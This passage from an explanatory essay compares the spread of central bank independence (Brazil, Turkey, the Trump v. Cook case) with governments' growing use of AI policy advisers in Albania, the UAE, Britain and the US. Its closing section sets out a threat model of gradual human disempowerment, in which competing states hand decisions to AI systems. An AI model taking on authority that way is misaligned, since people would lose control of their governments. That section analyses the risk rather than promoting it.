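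The training reached central bankers but not finance ministers, members of parliament or voters, many of whom had good reason to miss the old arrangements. State enterprises had relied on cheap credit, and some of the new private banks had made money from inflation, like the Brazilian banks that Posen described. In Johnson's account, the new central bankers were torn between an international community whose principles they shared and national politics in which few people shared them. Korea had changed its law, but its finance ministry kept many of its old habits. In the post-communist countries, central banks changed their habits quickly but had few outside supporters when a government wanted its power back, as Vladimir Putin did soon after he became president of Russia.

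## Holdouts, political pressure and reversals

If investors, lenders and rivals compelled governments to give up control of monetary policy, governments that refused or reversed the reform should have suffered serious harm soon afterwards. Brazil had no independence law until 2021, and Turkey passed one but later overrode it. In Russia, Putin's government gave a council of outsiders more power over the central bank. Gerashchenko, who had returned as governor in 1998, opposed the change and resigned in 2002. The US president has been trying since August 2025 to remove a member of the Federal Reserve's board.

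### Brazil's long wait

Brazil's central bank opened in 1965 with directors on fixed terms, but a new military president forced out the first governor two years later. Later presidents could dismiss governors at will, and few governors lasted long. Inflation reached almost 2,500 per cent in 1993. The launch of the real brought it down the next year, though the bank's legal position had not changed. After a run on the currency in January 1999, the bank adopted an inflation target, and governments mostly let it set interest rates to meet it.

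The arrangement faced its hardest test in 2002, when investors expected Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, a left-wing former union leader, to win the presidency. They sold the real and demanded about 24 percentage points more interest on Brazil's dollar bonds than on American ones. Lula won and chose Henrique Meirelles, a former head of BankBoston who had just been elected to Congress for a rival party, as central bank governor. He let Meirelles raise the policy rate to 26.5 per cent, and by the end of 2003 the premium on the bonds was below 5 points. Lula also kept tight control of the budget and had a large IMF loan, so the central bank was not the only cause of the fall. Investors returned even though the president could dismiss the governor at any time.

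Lula's first government told the IMF it intended to give Brazil's central bank legal autonomy. It repaid the IMF early, in 2005, and did not enact the law.

Relying on custom caused problems under Lula's successor, Dilma Rousseff, who wanted lower interest rates. Between August 2011 and October 2012 the bank cut its rate from 12.5 to 7.25 per cent, although inflation stayed above the 4.5 per cent target. It began raising the rate again in 2013, but inflation still reached 10.7 per cent in 2015, partly because the government released fuel and electricity prices it had held down. Rousseff had won re-election in October 2014, before most of the harm was felt.

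Brazil's Congress passed a central bank independence law in February 2021. Governors of the bank now serve four-year terms that begin halfway through a president's term, and the president needs a Senate majority to dismiss one for poor performance. The government still sets the inflation target. Neither pressure from a lender nor an inflation crisis explains the timing, because Brazil had no IMF programme at the time, inflation had been 4.5 per cent in 2020 and the policy rate was at a record low of 2 per cent.

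When Lula returned to office in 2023, a governor he had not chosen was holding the rate at 13.75 per cent. Lula attacked him for months but could not replace him until January 2025. His own choice, Gabriel Galípolo, raised the rate from 12.25 to 15 per cent by June. The law probably protected the first governor, but it cannot explain why Galípolo went against the wishes of the president who had picked him. Galípolo, too, may have feared what investors would do if he gave way.

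Brazil is weak evidence that governments could safely ignore the demand for independence. It had no central bank independence law for 22 years after adopting its inflation target, but for most of that time it behaved much as the law would have required. Investors seem to have insisted on this behavior and cared much less about the law.

### Turkey's reversal

Turkey rewrote its central bank law in April 2001, two months after a banking and currency crisis and while it was negotiating a larger IMF loan. The law made price stability the bank's main goal, let the bank choose its instruments and banned it from lending to the treasury. Inflation fell from 69 per cent at the end of 2001 to 9 per cent at the end of 2004.

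Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, believes that high interest rates cause inflation, the opposite of what nearly all economists think. In July 2018, with new powers under a revised constitution, he took over the appointment of the central bank governor by decree and cut the term from five years to four. He dismissed Murat Çetinkaya in July 2019 for not cutting rates, and Murat Uysal in November 2020 after the lira slumped. He removed the next governor, Naci Ağbal, after four months, two days after Ağbal had raised the rate to 19 per cent. On the next trading day the lira lost as much as 15 per cent. Ağbal's successor began cutting rates in September 2021, when inflation was almost 20 per cent.

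| Date | Event | Policy rate | Annual inflation | Lira per US dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Erdoğan dismisses Çetinkaya | 24% | 17% | 5.7 |
| March 2021 | Erdoğan dismisses Ağbal | 19% | 16% | 7.2 just before |
| December 2021 | Fourth monthly cut in a row | 14% | 36% | 13 |
| October 2022 | Inflation peaks | 10.5% | 86% | 19 |
| May 2023 | Erdoğan wins re-election | 8.5% | 40% | 20 |
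| March 2024 | Policy rate peaks | 50% | 69% | 32 |
| December 2025 | Cuts under way again | 38% | 31% | 43 |

Official figures show that prices in Turkey rose 3.7-fold in the three years to December 2023. Energy costs pushed up inflation everywhere in 2022, but euro area inflation peaked at under 11 per cent in the same month that Turkey's reached 86 per cent. In December 2021, the treasury and the central bank promised to compensate savers who kept their money in lira if the currency fell. Largely because of that promise, the central bank lost 818 billion lira in 2023, about 3 per cent of GDP.

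Erdoğan gained politically from pressing the central bank to cut interest rates. The economy grew by about 11 per cent in 2021, inflation reduced the real value of fixed-rate debts, and he won the presidential election of May 2023. By then the bank had spent so much foreign currency defending the lira that it owed more foreign currency than it held. Within weeks he appointed a finance minister whom investors trusted, and new central bank governors then raised the rate from 8.5 to 50 per cent. Voters felt those increases before inflation came down, and his party lost the local elections of March 2024.

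Turkey fits the finding of Acemoglu and colleagues that a central bank law does little where nothing restrains the executive. It also fits Romer and Romer's point about mistaken beliefs, since Erdoğan had heard the standard advice many times and thought it was wrong. He changed the policy but kept his power over governors, so the current governor keeps his freedom only as long as Erdoğan sees the need for it.

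### The attempt to remove Lisa Cook

On 20 August 2025 William Pulte, the head of a US housing agency, published a letter accusing Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, of mortgage fraud. He alleged that in 2021, before she joined the Fed, she had claimed two homes at once as her main residence. Within half an hour President Donald Trump posted that she "must resign, now!!!", and five days later he told her she was dismissed. No president had tried to fire a governor in the Fed's 111-year history. Cook denied the charge and sued.

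A single seat matters because the board's seven governors serve staggered 14-year terms, so one term normally ends every two years. A president who waits for terms to end will fill two seats in four years and needs four for a majority. If he could dismiss governors on any pretext, he would not have to wait.

By law, a president can remove a Federal Reserve governor only "for cause". In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the government argued that courts could not review the president's judgement of what counted as cause, that any concern about a governor's integrity was enough, and that a court could not keep a governor in office while she sued. On 29 June, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected all three arguments 5–4, because accepting any of them would have let presidents fire governors at will. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that cause must meet "a substantial threshold", which depends on how serious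 the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the job. He warned that otherwise any past misstep could become a pretext for removal, and governors would know this when they voted.

The Court ruled only on procedure. It did not decide whether Cook had committed fraud or whether the allegation would amount to cause. It held that Trump should have explained the evidence to her and given her a way to reply and a deadline, and that a social media post did none of this. In a footnote, the Court added that he was free to try again.

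He did so in October. CBS News' *Trump creates committee to probe allegations of mortgage fraud* calls the new panel the latest step in his renewed effort to fire her. The White House named it a "committee of inquiry", a phrase that appears in the Court's opinion, where Roberts described how President Taft had investigated two customs officials before dismissing them. The Los Angeles Times' *Federal Reserve’s Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* lists its three members as Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, and two other Trump appointees. Cook's lawyer called the committee a façade for a decision already made and said she would not attend. The committee had already warned that it might hold her absence against her. It first summoned her for early November and has since moved the hearing to 14 December, the date in EconoTimes' *Lisa Cook Declines Dec. 14 Hearing in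 White House Removal Inquiry* (2026).

After more than a year of pressure, Trump has not removed Cook or got the lower rates he wanted. *Fed-Gouverneurin Lisa Cook* (2026), a German investors' page from 23 November, reports that on 28 October she was one of two members who wanted to raise rates at once, while the other ten voted to leave them at 3.75 to 4 per cent. It also says that markets expected a rate rise in December, and cites an estimate by TD Cowen, an investment bank, that Trump has about a 25 per cent chance of removing her. Jerome Powell, whom Kevin Warsh succeeded as chairman in May 2026, has stayed on the board as an ordinary governor, according to Tin Tức's *Thống đốc Fed Lisa Cook từ chối điều trần tại Nhà Trắng*, so Trump has one fewer vacancy to fill.

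### Why the Court made an exception for the Fed

On the same day, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court voted 6–3 to uphold Trump's dismissal of Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law (Reuters, *Supreme Court strengthens Trump’s hold on key levers of government power*, 2026). According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the Court overturned a 1935 decision that had protected the commission's members, on the grounds that their work falls "well within the heartland of executive power". The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) concludes that the Fed is, for now, the only exception to the rule that presidents can dismiss senior executive officers at will.

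Roberts based the exception on history. The First Bank of the United States, chartered in 1791, answered to private shareholders, as did 20 of the 25 directors of the Second Bank, chartered in 1816. Alexander Hamilton, who proposed the First Bank, had argued that "suspicion" of political control would ruin a bank's credit when the country most needed it. He was making the credibility argument nearly two centuries before Kydland and Prescott. Roberts added that the Fed sets its own budget and that representatives of its privately owned regional banks help set interest rates. He concluded that the founders had wanted to keep monetary policy free from political interference, and that the Fed continues their arrangement.

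Congress let the First Bank lapse in 1811, and President Andrew Jackson vetoed the renewal of the Second in 1832 and then won re-election. The country then had no central bank for almost 80 years. Roberts used the financial panics of that period to show why independence matters, though they are better evidence for having a central bank than for having an independent one. Justice Clarence Thomas objected that the early banks, unlike the Fed, did not regulate anybody. Justice Amy Coney Barrett saw "serious tension" between the two rulings and thought the Court should not have settled the question in an emergency application. The Court had already set the Fed apart in an order of May 2025. Justice Elena Kagan found this puzzling because the Fed works much like the agencies that lost their protection (The Washington Times, 2025).

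Technical skill did not protect those agencies. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned the Slaughter ruling would disrupt bodies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, which Congress designed to make decisions based on nonpartisan expertise. If the law protects the Fed because of its historical origins and special subject, a new expert body could not expect the same protection for its competence alone.

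### Pressure in public

Most political pressure on central banks stops short of dismissal. The economist Carola Binder (2021) searched news archives for reports of it at 118 central banks from 2010 to 2018, when most of them already had the legal independence that the reforms of the 1990s had brought. According to *Jawboning the Fed* (Baretti, Collodel and Zacché, 2026), she found that inflation tended to be higher after politicians had pressed for easier money. This does not prove that the banks gave in, because politicians complain most about high interest rates, and rates are high where inflation is already a problem. News reports also miss private pressure, such as a minister's phone call to the governor, so her count is a minimum.

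Baretti and her colleagues asked whether investors take public pressure seriously. If everybody believed that the Fed was fully independent, investors would not change their forecasts of future rates when a president demanded a cut. The researchers collected 11,696 Reuters articles from 1988 to 2025 that mentioned a politician, the Fed and monetary policy. They had three AI language models classify the articles and kept a classification when at least two agreed. After removing duplicates, commentary and statements by people out of office, they had 666 cases of pressure, 579 for easier money and 87 for tighter money.

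They then measured how the price of federal funds futures, which pay out according to the Fed's future interest rate, moved on those days. They allowed for Fed announcements, jobs reports, oil and share prices, inflation and unemployment.

| Contract | Fall in expected rate per demand for easier money, 1988–2025 | Same, without Trump's presidencies |
|---|---|---|
| Current month | 0.91 basis points | 1.58 |
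| One month ahead | 0.62 | 1.37 |
| Two months ahead | 0.57 | 1.37 |
| Three months ahead | 0.50 | 1.24 |

A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point and the Fed usually moves by 25 of them, so 0.91 amounts to raising the chance of a cut by 3.7 percentage points. If the effects added up, twenty such demands would amount to less than one ordinary cut. Demands for tighter money had no clear effect, though with only 87 cases a modest effect could have gone undetected. Longer-term interest rates, market forecasts of inflation and measures of financial nervousness did not react. The dollar fell a little, but the fall was clear only outside the Trump years.

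Politicians ask for rate cuts when the economy is weak, which is also when investors expect them, so investors may be reacting to the economy rather than to the pressure. Baretti and colleagues reply that a weak economy calls for lower rates whoever sits on the board, yet the response was about 1.5 basis points larger when the president's party had appointed most of its members. This is some evidence of political influence, but the majority changed only a few times in 38 years, so the comparison may pick up other differences between administrations. They also suggest that the effect was smaller under Trump because investors stop reacting to constant pressure, or because they judged his threats differently, but they cannot tell which from their data.

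On this evidence, public pressure from a president on the Fed slightly lowers expected rates without a visible adverse reaction from investors. Trump's second term may be an exception. Baretti and colleagues cite early work by Frankovic and Karau, who found that his interventions still lowered expected short-term rates but also came with a rising gold price, more volatile markets and falling shares. An average over 38 years of mostly verbal pressure cannot show how much harm an attempt to dismiss a governor does.

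### More tasks, more critics

The case for taking interest rates away from politicians assumed that central banks had a narrow job and one main tool. They took on much more after the financial crisis of 2008. With short-term rates near zero, they created money to buy government bonds, a policy known as quantitative easing. The Fed's assets grew from about $0.9 trillion before the crisis to almost $9 trillion in 2022. Brown had taken bank supervision away from the Bank of England in 1997, but Britain gave it back in 2013. The ECB began supervising the euro area's largest banks in 2014.

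Each new task brought new opponents. When the Fed began a second round of bond purchases in November 2010, the Republican leaders in Congress wrote to its chairman urging him to stop. The episode is one of the few clusters of pressure for tighter money in Baretti and colleagues' data. In 2020 Germany's constitutional court ruled that the ECB had not properly justified one of its bond-buying programmes, even though Germany had insisted on the ECB's independence. The bond purchases also exposed taxpayers directly to losses. When interest rates rose in 2022, central banks had to pay commercial banks more interest on the money created for the purchases than they earned on the bonds. The British treasury had promised to cover such losses and has paid the Bank of England tens of billions of pounds.

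Buying bonds to cut long-term interest rates raises the price of houses and shares, which helps their owners. Supervising banks means deciding which of them to close. These choices have winners and losers, and by Alesina and Tabellini's reasoning elected politicians should make more of them. A finance minister could originally say that the central bank did one technical job under a published target. That is harder to say of an institution with trillions in assets and power over individual firms.

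The *Cook* majority upheld the Fed's structure with its existing powers, but in a footnote it left open whether Congress could give the Fed more regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy". A wider remit could now weaken the Fed's legal protection as well as its political support.

### What defection costs, and when

Investors sold the Turkish lira on the first trading day after Ağbal's dismissal. Inflation responded more slowly. It nearly doubled in the three months after the central bank began cutting interest rates in September 2021, then peaked ten months later. In Brazil, where the central bank's retreat was milder, inflation peaked more than four years after the first rate cut of 2011. Government borrowing costs rise most slowly, because higher rates apply only as old bonds fall due and are replaced.

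The delay before the costs appear does not fully explain why governments risk putting pressure on central banks. Rousseff faced voters before the cost was clear, as the model with an impatient politician would predict, but Erdoğan won an election seven months after inflation of 86 per cent. He gave way when Turkey no longer had the foreign currency to pay for imports or defend its exchange rate. That constraint depends on a country owing money it cannot print. The United States borrows in dollars, and the mild response to four decades of pressure suggests that it could go a good deal further than Turkey before investors forced a president to stop.

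McCallum's objection that a government can always take the power back has therefore held in Turkey but not yet in the United States, where judges have so far made the difference. A court reinstated Cook 15 days after Trump dismissed her, while Turkey took almost four years to change course after dismissing Çetinkaya. But the judges who kept Cook in her job did so by a one-vote majority, and they ruled on how Trump had dismissed her. If the committee finds cause in December and Trump dismisses her again, they will have to decide whether an alleged false statement on a mortgage form is sufficient cause.

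## How governments use AI policy advice now

No government has given an AI system the kind of protected authority that central banks gained in the 1990s. Several have used AI to advise ministers, draft laws or sort through regulations, and some have made large claims about the results. Hardly any of these uses required a new statute, so researchers have no measure like the Cukierman index, which scores central bank independence from legislation. Most of the evidence comes from government announcements and press reports.

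### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as his minister for public procurement. Diella had started that year as an assistant on a government website, helping people get official documents. According to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*, Rama said it would manage and award all public tenders, making them completely free of corruption. The government gave no details of human oversight. The president's decree made Rama legally responsible for the virtual minister.

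The government has since scaled back its plan. MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* noted that the government would not leave procurement to Diella alone. According to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, economy minister Delina Ibrahimaj later spoke of bringing AI into procurement by the autumn of the following year, which implies that it was not yet in use. In November 2026 Rama announced a second system, Gjoni, to handle some procurement tasks, and said that losing bidders would be able to check the process by hand. He admitted that this was "contrary to what was said at the beginning", in remarks published in Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*.

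Albania wants to join the European Union by 2030, and MIR Online describes fighting corruption as the EU's central demand. This resembles conditionality, except that the EU asked for cleaner procurement and Rama chose AI to demonstrate it. He did not claim that other countries were getting ahead by using AI.

His argument for Diella was also more about trust than expertise, since he stressed that it has no personal interests. But bidders would have to trust whoever builds and runs the software. 24 Orë's *OCCRP* relays a report by a network of investigative journalists that the agency that created Diella is under investigation over rigged tenders. McCallum's objection that central bank contracts only move the temptation somewhere else also applies to Diella.

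### AI advisers in the Emirati cabinet

In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced that it would use AI to draft new laws and review existing ones, according to The Decoder's *UAE bets big on AI to literally rewrite the rules*. The system is still under development. Maryam Al Hammadi, the cabinet's secretary-general, said in November that the government hoped to release it next year and to speed up lawmaking by as much as 70 per cent (Al Bayan, *مريم الحمادي*, 2026). The system would link laws to court rulings, public services and public opinion, and monitor changes abroad. It would then identify gaps in the law and propose drafts for specialists to review.

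The Cabinet AI Advisor, which the UAE cabinet approved on 2 September 2026, comes closer to policy advice. It consists of 32 specialised AI programs that assess the financial, economic, social and environmental effects of each proposal, according to *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting* (2026) from WAM, the state news agency. It also connects each proposal to past cabinet decisions and gives ministers a final recommendation, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026).

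Ministers formally make the decisions. In January Al Hammadi said that responsibility and authority "must always remain firmly human" (UAE Cabinet's *Maryam Al Hammadi* (2026)), and the government's white paper on AI lawmaking makes human judgement the final authority, according to Gulf News' *UAE introduces inaugural whitepaper on regulatory intelligence at Davos*. But the September meeting also approved a system for issuing cabinet decisions with AI support, to keep work going and speed up decisions. The announcement does not specify what a minister must do before such a decision takes effect.

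Deadlines could matter more than the formal rule, because a minister who has to decide twice as fast has less time to find reasons to disagree. In November the UAE cabinet adopted a strategy that aims to move half of government operations to AI agents and to at least halve the time needed to develop strategies (WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026)).

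The UAE's leaders describe AI in competitive terms. Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, the prime minister, wants his government to be "the fastest, the most efficient", and his September statement cited a first-place world ranking for AI adoption. These statements express a desire to lead, whereas the investor argument for central bank independence concerned pressure on countries that feared the consequences of being left behind.

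The Cabinet AI Advisor also compares every proposal with what the government regards as the world's best practice. Governments used to learn about foreign models through conferences, lenders and visiting advisers, but the Advisor would make the comparison a routine step in each decision. Whether this leads ministers to copy other countries more often will depend on how they treat its recommendations, and the government has not announced figures on how often they reject them.

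### Everyday tools in Britain, Sweden and the United States

The British government's tools are less ambitious, but officials have tested some of them. In January 2025 the government's Incubator for AI announced a set of tools named Humphrey. Redbox summarised documents and drafted briefings. Parlex searched past parliamentary debates to help officials work out how MPs might react to a proposal. Consult sorted public responses to government consultations into themes.

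Consult was first used live in 2025, to find themes in more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. Officials checked its themes against their own and found a close match. This shows that the tool can replace some tedious work, but a test of agreement with officials cannot show that it identifies the public's views more accurately than they do.

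British ministers justified these tools mainly by the time and money they would save. When Keir Starmer, the prime minister, talked that month about winning a global race, he was discussing how to attract AI companies. Evidence of the savings is mixed. In a trial of Microsoft's Copilot assistant in late 2024, 20,000 civil servants estimated that it saved them 26 minutes a day on average. A smaller evaluation at the Department for Business and Trade found no sound evidence that the time saved made staff more productive.

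American agencies have gone further in letting AI make the first judgement about a policy. In July 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that the Department of Government Efficiency, President Trump's cost-cutting team, had built a tool to find which of about 200,000 federal regulations the law no longer required. The housing department had used it to decide on more than 1,000 sections of its rules in under two weeks. An employee there told the newspaper that the tool had misread the law several times. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the transportation department planned to draft new rules with Google's Gemini, which officials expected to produce a draft in about 20 minutes.

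Some politicians consult AI without any official system. Ulf Kristersson, Sweden's prime minister, said in August 2025 that he often asked chatbots for a second opinion, including on what others had done and whether he should do the opposite. Critics objected that Swedes had not voted for a chatbot. In Britain, records released to *New Scientist* showed that Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, had asked ChatGPT why small businesses were slow to adopt AI. Neither man said he followed the answers, and without these disclosures nobody outside their offices would have known they had asked.

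### Whether officials follow the advice

The best experiment on public servants found little sign of blind obedience to algorithms. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc asked Dutch participants to make a decision about teachers' contracts. Participants saw a prediction of each teacher's performance, attributed to either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other information that contradicted it. In two studies of the general public and one of 1,345 civil servants, people were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert.

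The civil servants had a recent reason to be cautious. Shortly before the study, it emerged that the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of an algorithm that treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. The experiment also compared one source of advice with another, so it cannot show how much officials defer to advice in general.

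Officials seem more willing to accept advice they already agree with. In *'Just like I thought'* (2023), Friso Selten and colleagues gave 124 Dutch police officers recommendations from a mock crime-prediction system. The officers trusted and followed the recommendations that matched their own judgement, and explaining the system's reasoning made no difference. Advice used this way would change few decisions, though it could make officials more confident in them.

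In real workplaces, officials vary widely in how often they follow algorithmic advice. *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (Kim et al., 2024) examines a city inspections department that gave its inspectors algorithmic advice on where to go. The algorithms predicted violations better than the inspectors did, but the inspectors overrode them, partly to pursue other goals, and the department's results did not improve. By contrast, Spanish police using VioGén, which rates the danger facing victims of domestic violence, kept the system's rating in about 95 per cent of cases, according to a 2022 audit by the Eticas Foundation.

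Fear of blame is probably one reason for the difference. A police officer who goes against the rating and gets it wrong may have to explain a death, while an inspector who visits the wrong restaurant risks very little. If blame is the reason, officials will defer most where a mistake would be most visible, whether or not the system is accurate. Kenneth Clarke expected voters to thank him for rejecting the Bank of England's published advice, which suggests that ministers are harder to embarrass.

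All this research concerns routine decisions about individual cases, and the systems gave scores or rankings. Modern chatbots argue for their recommendations and answer objections, which may make their advice harder to dismiss. The studies also don't show how ministers would behave.

### Why people feel they lose control

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, asked how the public would respond if officials handed work to AI. They treat this as a form of delegation, like giving authority to an independent central bank, and identify three problems. Outsiders may be unable to understand how the AI reaches its decisions. People may have no effective way to challenge those decisions. Governments may also lose the staff who could do the work, leaving nobody able to reverse the arrangement.

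The study tested these ideas on 1,198 people in Britain. Each participant read three short scenarios about tax, welfare and bail decisions. Some scenarios described human officials at work, and others described AI doing routine parts of the job well. The rest added a paragraph about one of the three problems. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, their trust in government and their sense that the country was losing control over important decisions.

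Reading about helpful AI raised both trust, from 3.21 to 3.71, and the sense of lost control, from 4.14 to about 4.50. Among participants whose text mentioned a problem, the sense of lost control rose to between 5.36 and 5.43, trust fell below its level under human officials, and 66 to 71 per cent wanted the state to use less AI.

A little over a quarter of the total rise in lost control therefore appeared before participants read about any drawback. The rest is less surprising, because reading about a danger usually makes people more worried about it. Participants also spent only a few minutes reacting to imaginary scenarios and had not used the services. Still, the result suggests that good performance alone might not make AI decisions acceptable to the public. Wuttke and colleagues call the danger "failure by success", in which early gains encourage governments to use AI more widely and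 the loss of control becomes obvious only later.

A ministry that stops training policy analysts because AI writes its briefings might later find none to hire. This worry has no close parallel in the central bank reforms, because a finance ministry that took back control of interest rates could hire the central bank's economists.

### Competition and copying among American states

Two studies of how US states make policy on AI show some of the same pressures that spread central bank independence. Neither is evidence that states follow advice from AI.

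Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, found that 31 states had set up committees to study AI and that 18 of these had published reports. The reports covered AI's benefits more than its risks, and states gave economic competitiveness as one reason for their interest in AI. A state that wants AI companies to invest there resembles a government trying to reassure bond buyers. But politicians commissioned these public reports, and competing for investment is a respectable motive to state publicly, so the reports may overstate how much it mattered.

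The second study, *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), offers clearer evidence of imitation. It covers 1,539 pages of advice about AI that 35 states and Puerto Rico had issued to schools. Some states had copied model text from TeachAI, a non-profit initiative, almost word for word. Wisconsin labelled some of its material as borrowed from Washington state. Seventy-eight per cent of the documents cited TeachAI, and when states cited each other, they mostly cited a few that had acted early, such as Oregon and Washington.

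The topics a state covered had no detectable connection with its politics, population or resources, which by itself is only weak evidence that states copied a template without asking whether it suited them. Nearly every document covered data privacy, academic integrity and algorithmic bias, so there was little variation on those topics to explain. Other topics varied much more, with 42 per cent of the documents discussing rural communities and 14 per cent tribal ones, but a comparison of only 36 documents could easily miss a modest connection. The copied text is better evidence, and it resembles the model laws that Western advisers supplied to post-communist parliaments.

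In 11 of the 36 guidance documents, officials disclosed using AI to prepare the text, which is the study's one small overlap with AI advice. Memon and colleagues did not examine whether AI had changed what the guidance recommended.

### Central banks as users of AI

Central banks already use AI to estimate economic growth before official figures appear, forecast inflation, analyse policies, supervise banks and plan how many banknotes to print. *Governance of AI adoption in central banks* (2025), a report from the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, describes these uses, none of which lets AI set an interest rate. The central banks of Brazil, Canada, Chile, Colombia, Mexico, Peru and the United States contributed to the report. It recommends ten precautions, including an inventory of AI tools and a committee to oversee them, and warns that text-generating AI needs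 more human supervision than other technology.

Jon Danielsson of the London School of Economics and Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada doubt that such caution will last. In *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (2023), they predict that AI will spread "by stealth" and take over increasingly high-level functions, even where the authorities would prefer to go slowly, because it is cheap and performs well on specific tasks. An AI forecast becomes the basis for a briefing, then for the options officials put to a committee, without anyone having to decide that the committee should defer to AI.

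Financial authorities also face competitive pressure to use AI, though from private firms rather than other states. VoxEU's *Artificial intelligence and financial stability* says that banks and investment firms are adopting AI quickly, and that the authorities "have no choice but to follow" if they want to remain effective. Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) add that AI helps private firms find ways around existing rules and makes financial crises unfold faster. This gives regulators a strong reason to use the same tools, because a crisis could otherwise end before they understand it.

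In *When artificial intelligence becomes a central banker*, Danielsson asks which tasks a central bank can safely hand over to AI. He and Uthemann suggest judging each task by six questions. The answers for three central bank tasks are roughly as follows.

| Question | Detecting money laundering | Setting interest rates | Handling a banking crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there enough data to learn from? | Yes, millions of payments a day | Not much: the Federal Reserve has held about 260 scheduled meetings since 1994 | No, crises are rare and each is different |
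| Do the rules stay the same? | Mostly | The target does, but the economy changes | No, governments often rewrite them in days |
| Is the objective clear? | Yes | Partly: the weight on jobs is open to dispute | No |
| Who has authority to decide? | One office | A committee | Several institutions, often in several countries |
| Can someone be held responsible? | Yes | Yes | Often unclear |
| How bad is a mistake? | Usually small | Large, but possible to correct | Potentially catastrophic |

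Setting interest rates is Alesina and Tabellini's clearest example of a decision for unelected experts, but it falls in the middle of the table and is therefore only a moderately good candidate for AI. The table also suggests that the case for AI is weakest in a crisis, when officials are under most pressure to act quickly and may be most tempted to rely on AI.

Central bankers have begun to teach one another these methods, as they taught their post-communist colleagues in the 1990s. SEACEN, a training centre for Asian central banks, ran an online course called "Practical use of AI in monetary policy" in April 2026, according to its *Economics of Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Monetary Policy*.

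### Where AI advice has beaten human advice

Forecasting contests are the best tests of AI against human judgement, because every question eventually has an answer. Organisers usually use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 70 per cent forecast for an event that occurs scores 0.3 squared, or 0.09, while always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25.

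ForecastBench, a running contest organised by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI models with superforecasters, people whom researchers selected for their outstanding forecasting records. In October 2025 the superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model 0.101, where lower is better. These are about the scores a forecaster would get by always giving the true outcome a probability of 72 per cent and 68 per cent respectively. The models had been improving steadily, and a simple projection had them matching the superforecasters in November 2026, with a margin of error from December 2025 to January 2028. Developers have since released much stronger models, so the superforecasters may already have lost their lead. AI had already overtaken most ordinary competitors by October 2025. In summer 2025 a system from Mantic, a British company, finished eighth in the Metaculus Cup, a contest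 with hundreds of entrants.

In a test closer to monetary policy, Miguel Faria-e-Castro and Fernando Leibovici, economists at the St. Louis Fed, had a Google language model forecast American inflation for 2019 to 2023 and compared its forecasts with a long-running survey of professional forecasters. The model's errors were smaller in most years, but its training text covered part of the period it was forecasting. The researchers told it to ignore information from after each forecast date, though there is no way to be sure that it could.

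Other evidence that AI performs better is even narrower. The BIS report cites Project Aurora, in which machine learning found money-laundering networks more effectively than traditional methods, but the test used artificial data.

No comparable test exists for choosing a policy. A forecast that a rate rise will cut inflation by half a point can be wrong, but a government must also decide whether that cut is worth the jobs lost, and there is no correct answer against which to score that decision. Even the factual part is hard to check, because nobody can observe what would have happened under the policy the government rejected. If a central bank recorded an AI system's recommended interest rate before every meeting and published the list five years later, readers would learn how often the bank had chosen a different rate, but they would still have to argue about which choice had been right.

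Such a record would be least useful when the experts share a mistake. Romer and Romer blame much of the inflation of the 1970s on a mistaken belief about unemployment. An AI system trained on the economics of 1965 would probably have shared that belief, and its agreement with the economists would have seemed to confirm it.

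## Would deference to AI advice spread the same way?

In the 1990s governments gave up control of interest rates within a few years of one another, most of them without good evidence that doing so would lower inflation at home. The argument that deference to AI advice will spread in a similar way has five steps:

1. AI systems come to give better policy advice than a government's own officials.
2. Governments that follow the advice grow faster, collect more tax or make fewer costly mistakes than rivals that don't.
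3. Voters, investors or lenders notice the difference.
4. Refusing the advice then costs a government more than following it.
5. Officials therefore follow the advice as a matter of course, even when they cannot judge it for themselves.

This could happen without a new law and without any AI system seeking power. But if each step had an 80 per cent chance of holding given the earlier ones, the conclusion would have only about a one in three chance of holding. The central bank record suggests that governments can also skip steps, because a minister who fears falling behind may act before anyone has shown that rivals are gaining.

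### Competition between states

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes the strongest published version of this argument. It describes how people might gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without a sudden AI takeover. It argues that countries that rely on people for defence, economic development and regulation could fall behind countries that give more power to AI. Rulers might also adopt AI administration because it could be cheaper and faster and, as long as they controlled it, would not build its own power base as human officials sometimes do. Politicians would still formally make the decisions, but they would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means.

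Central bank reform required politicians to give up a power, but a minister who consults an AI adviser keeps all formal powers. Deference could therefore spread under much weaker pressure than independence did.

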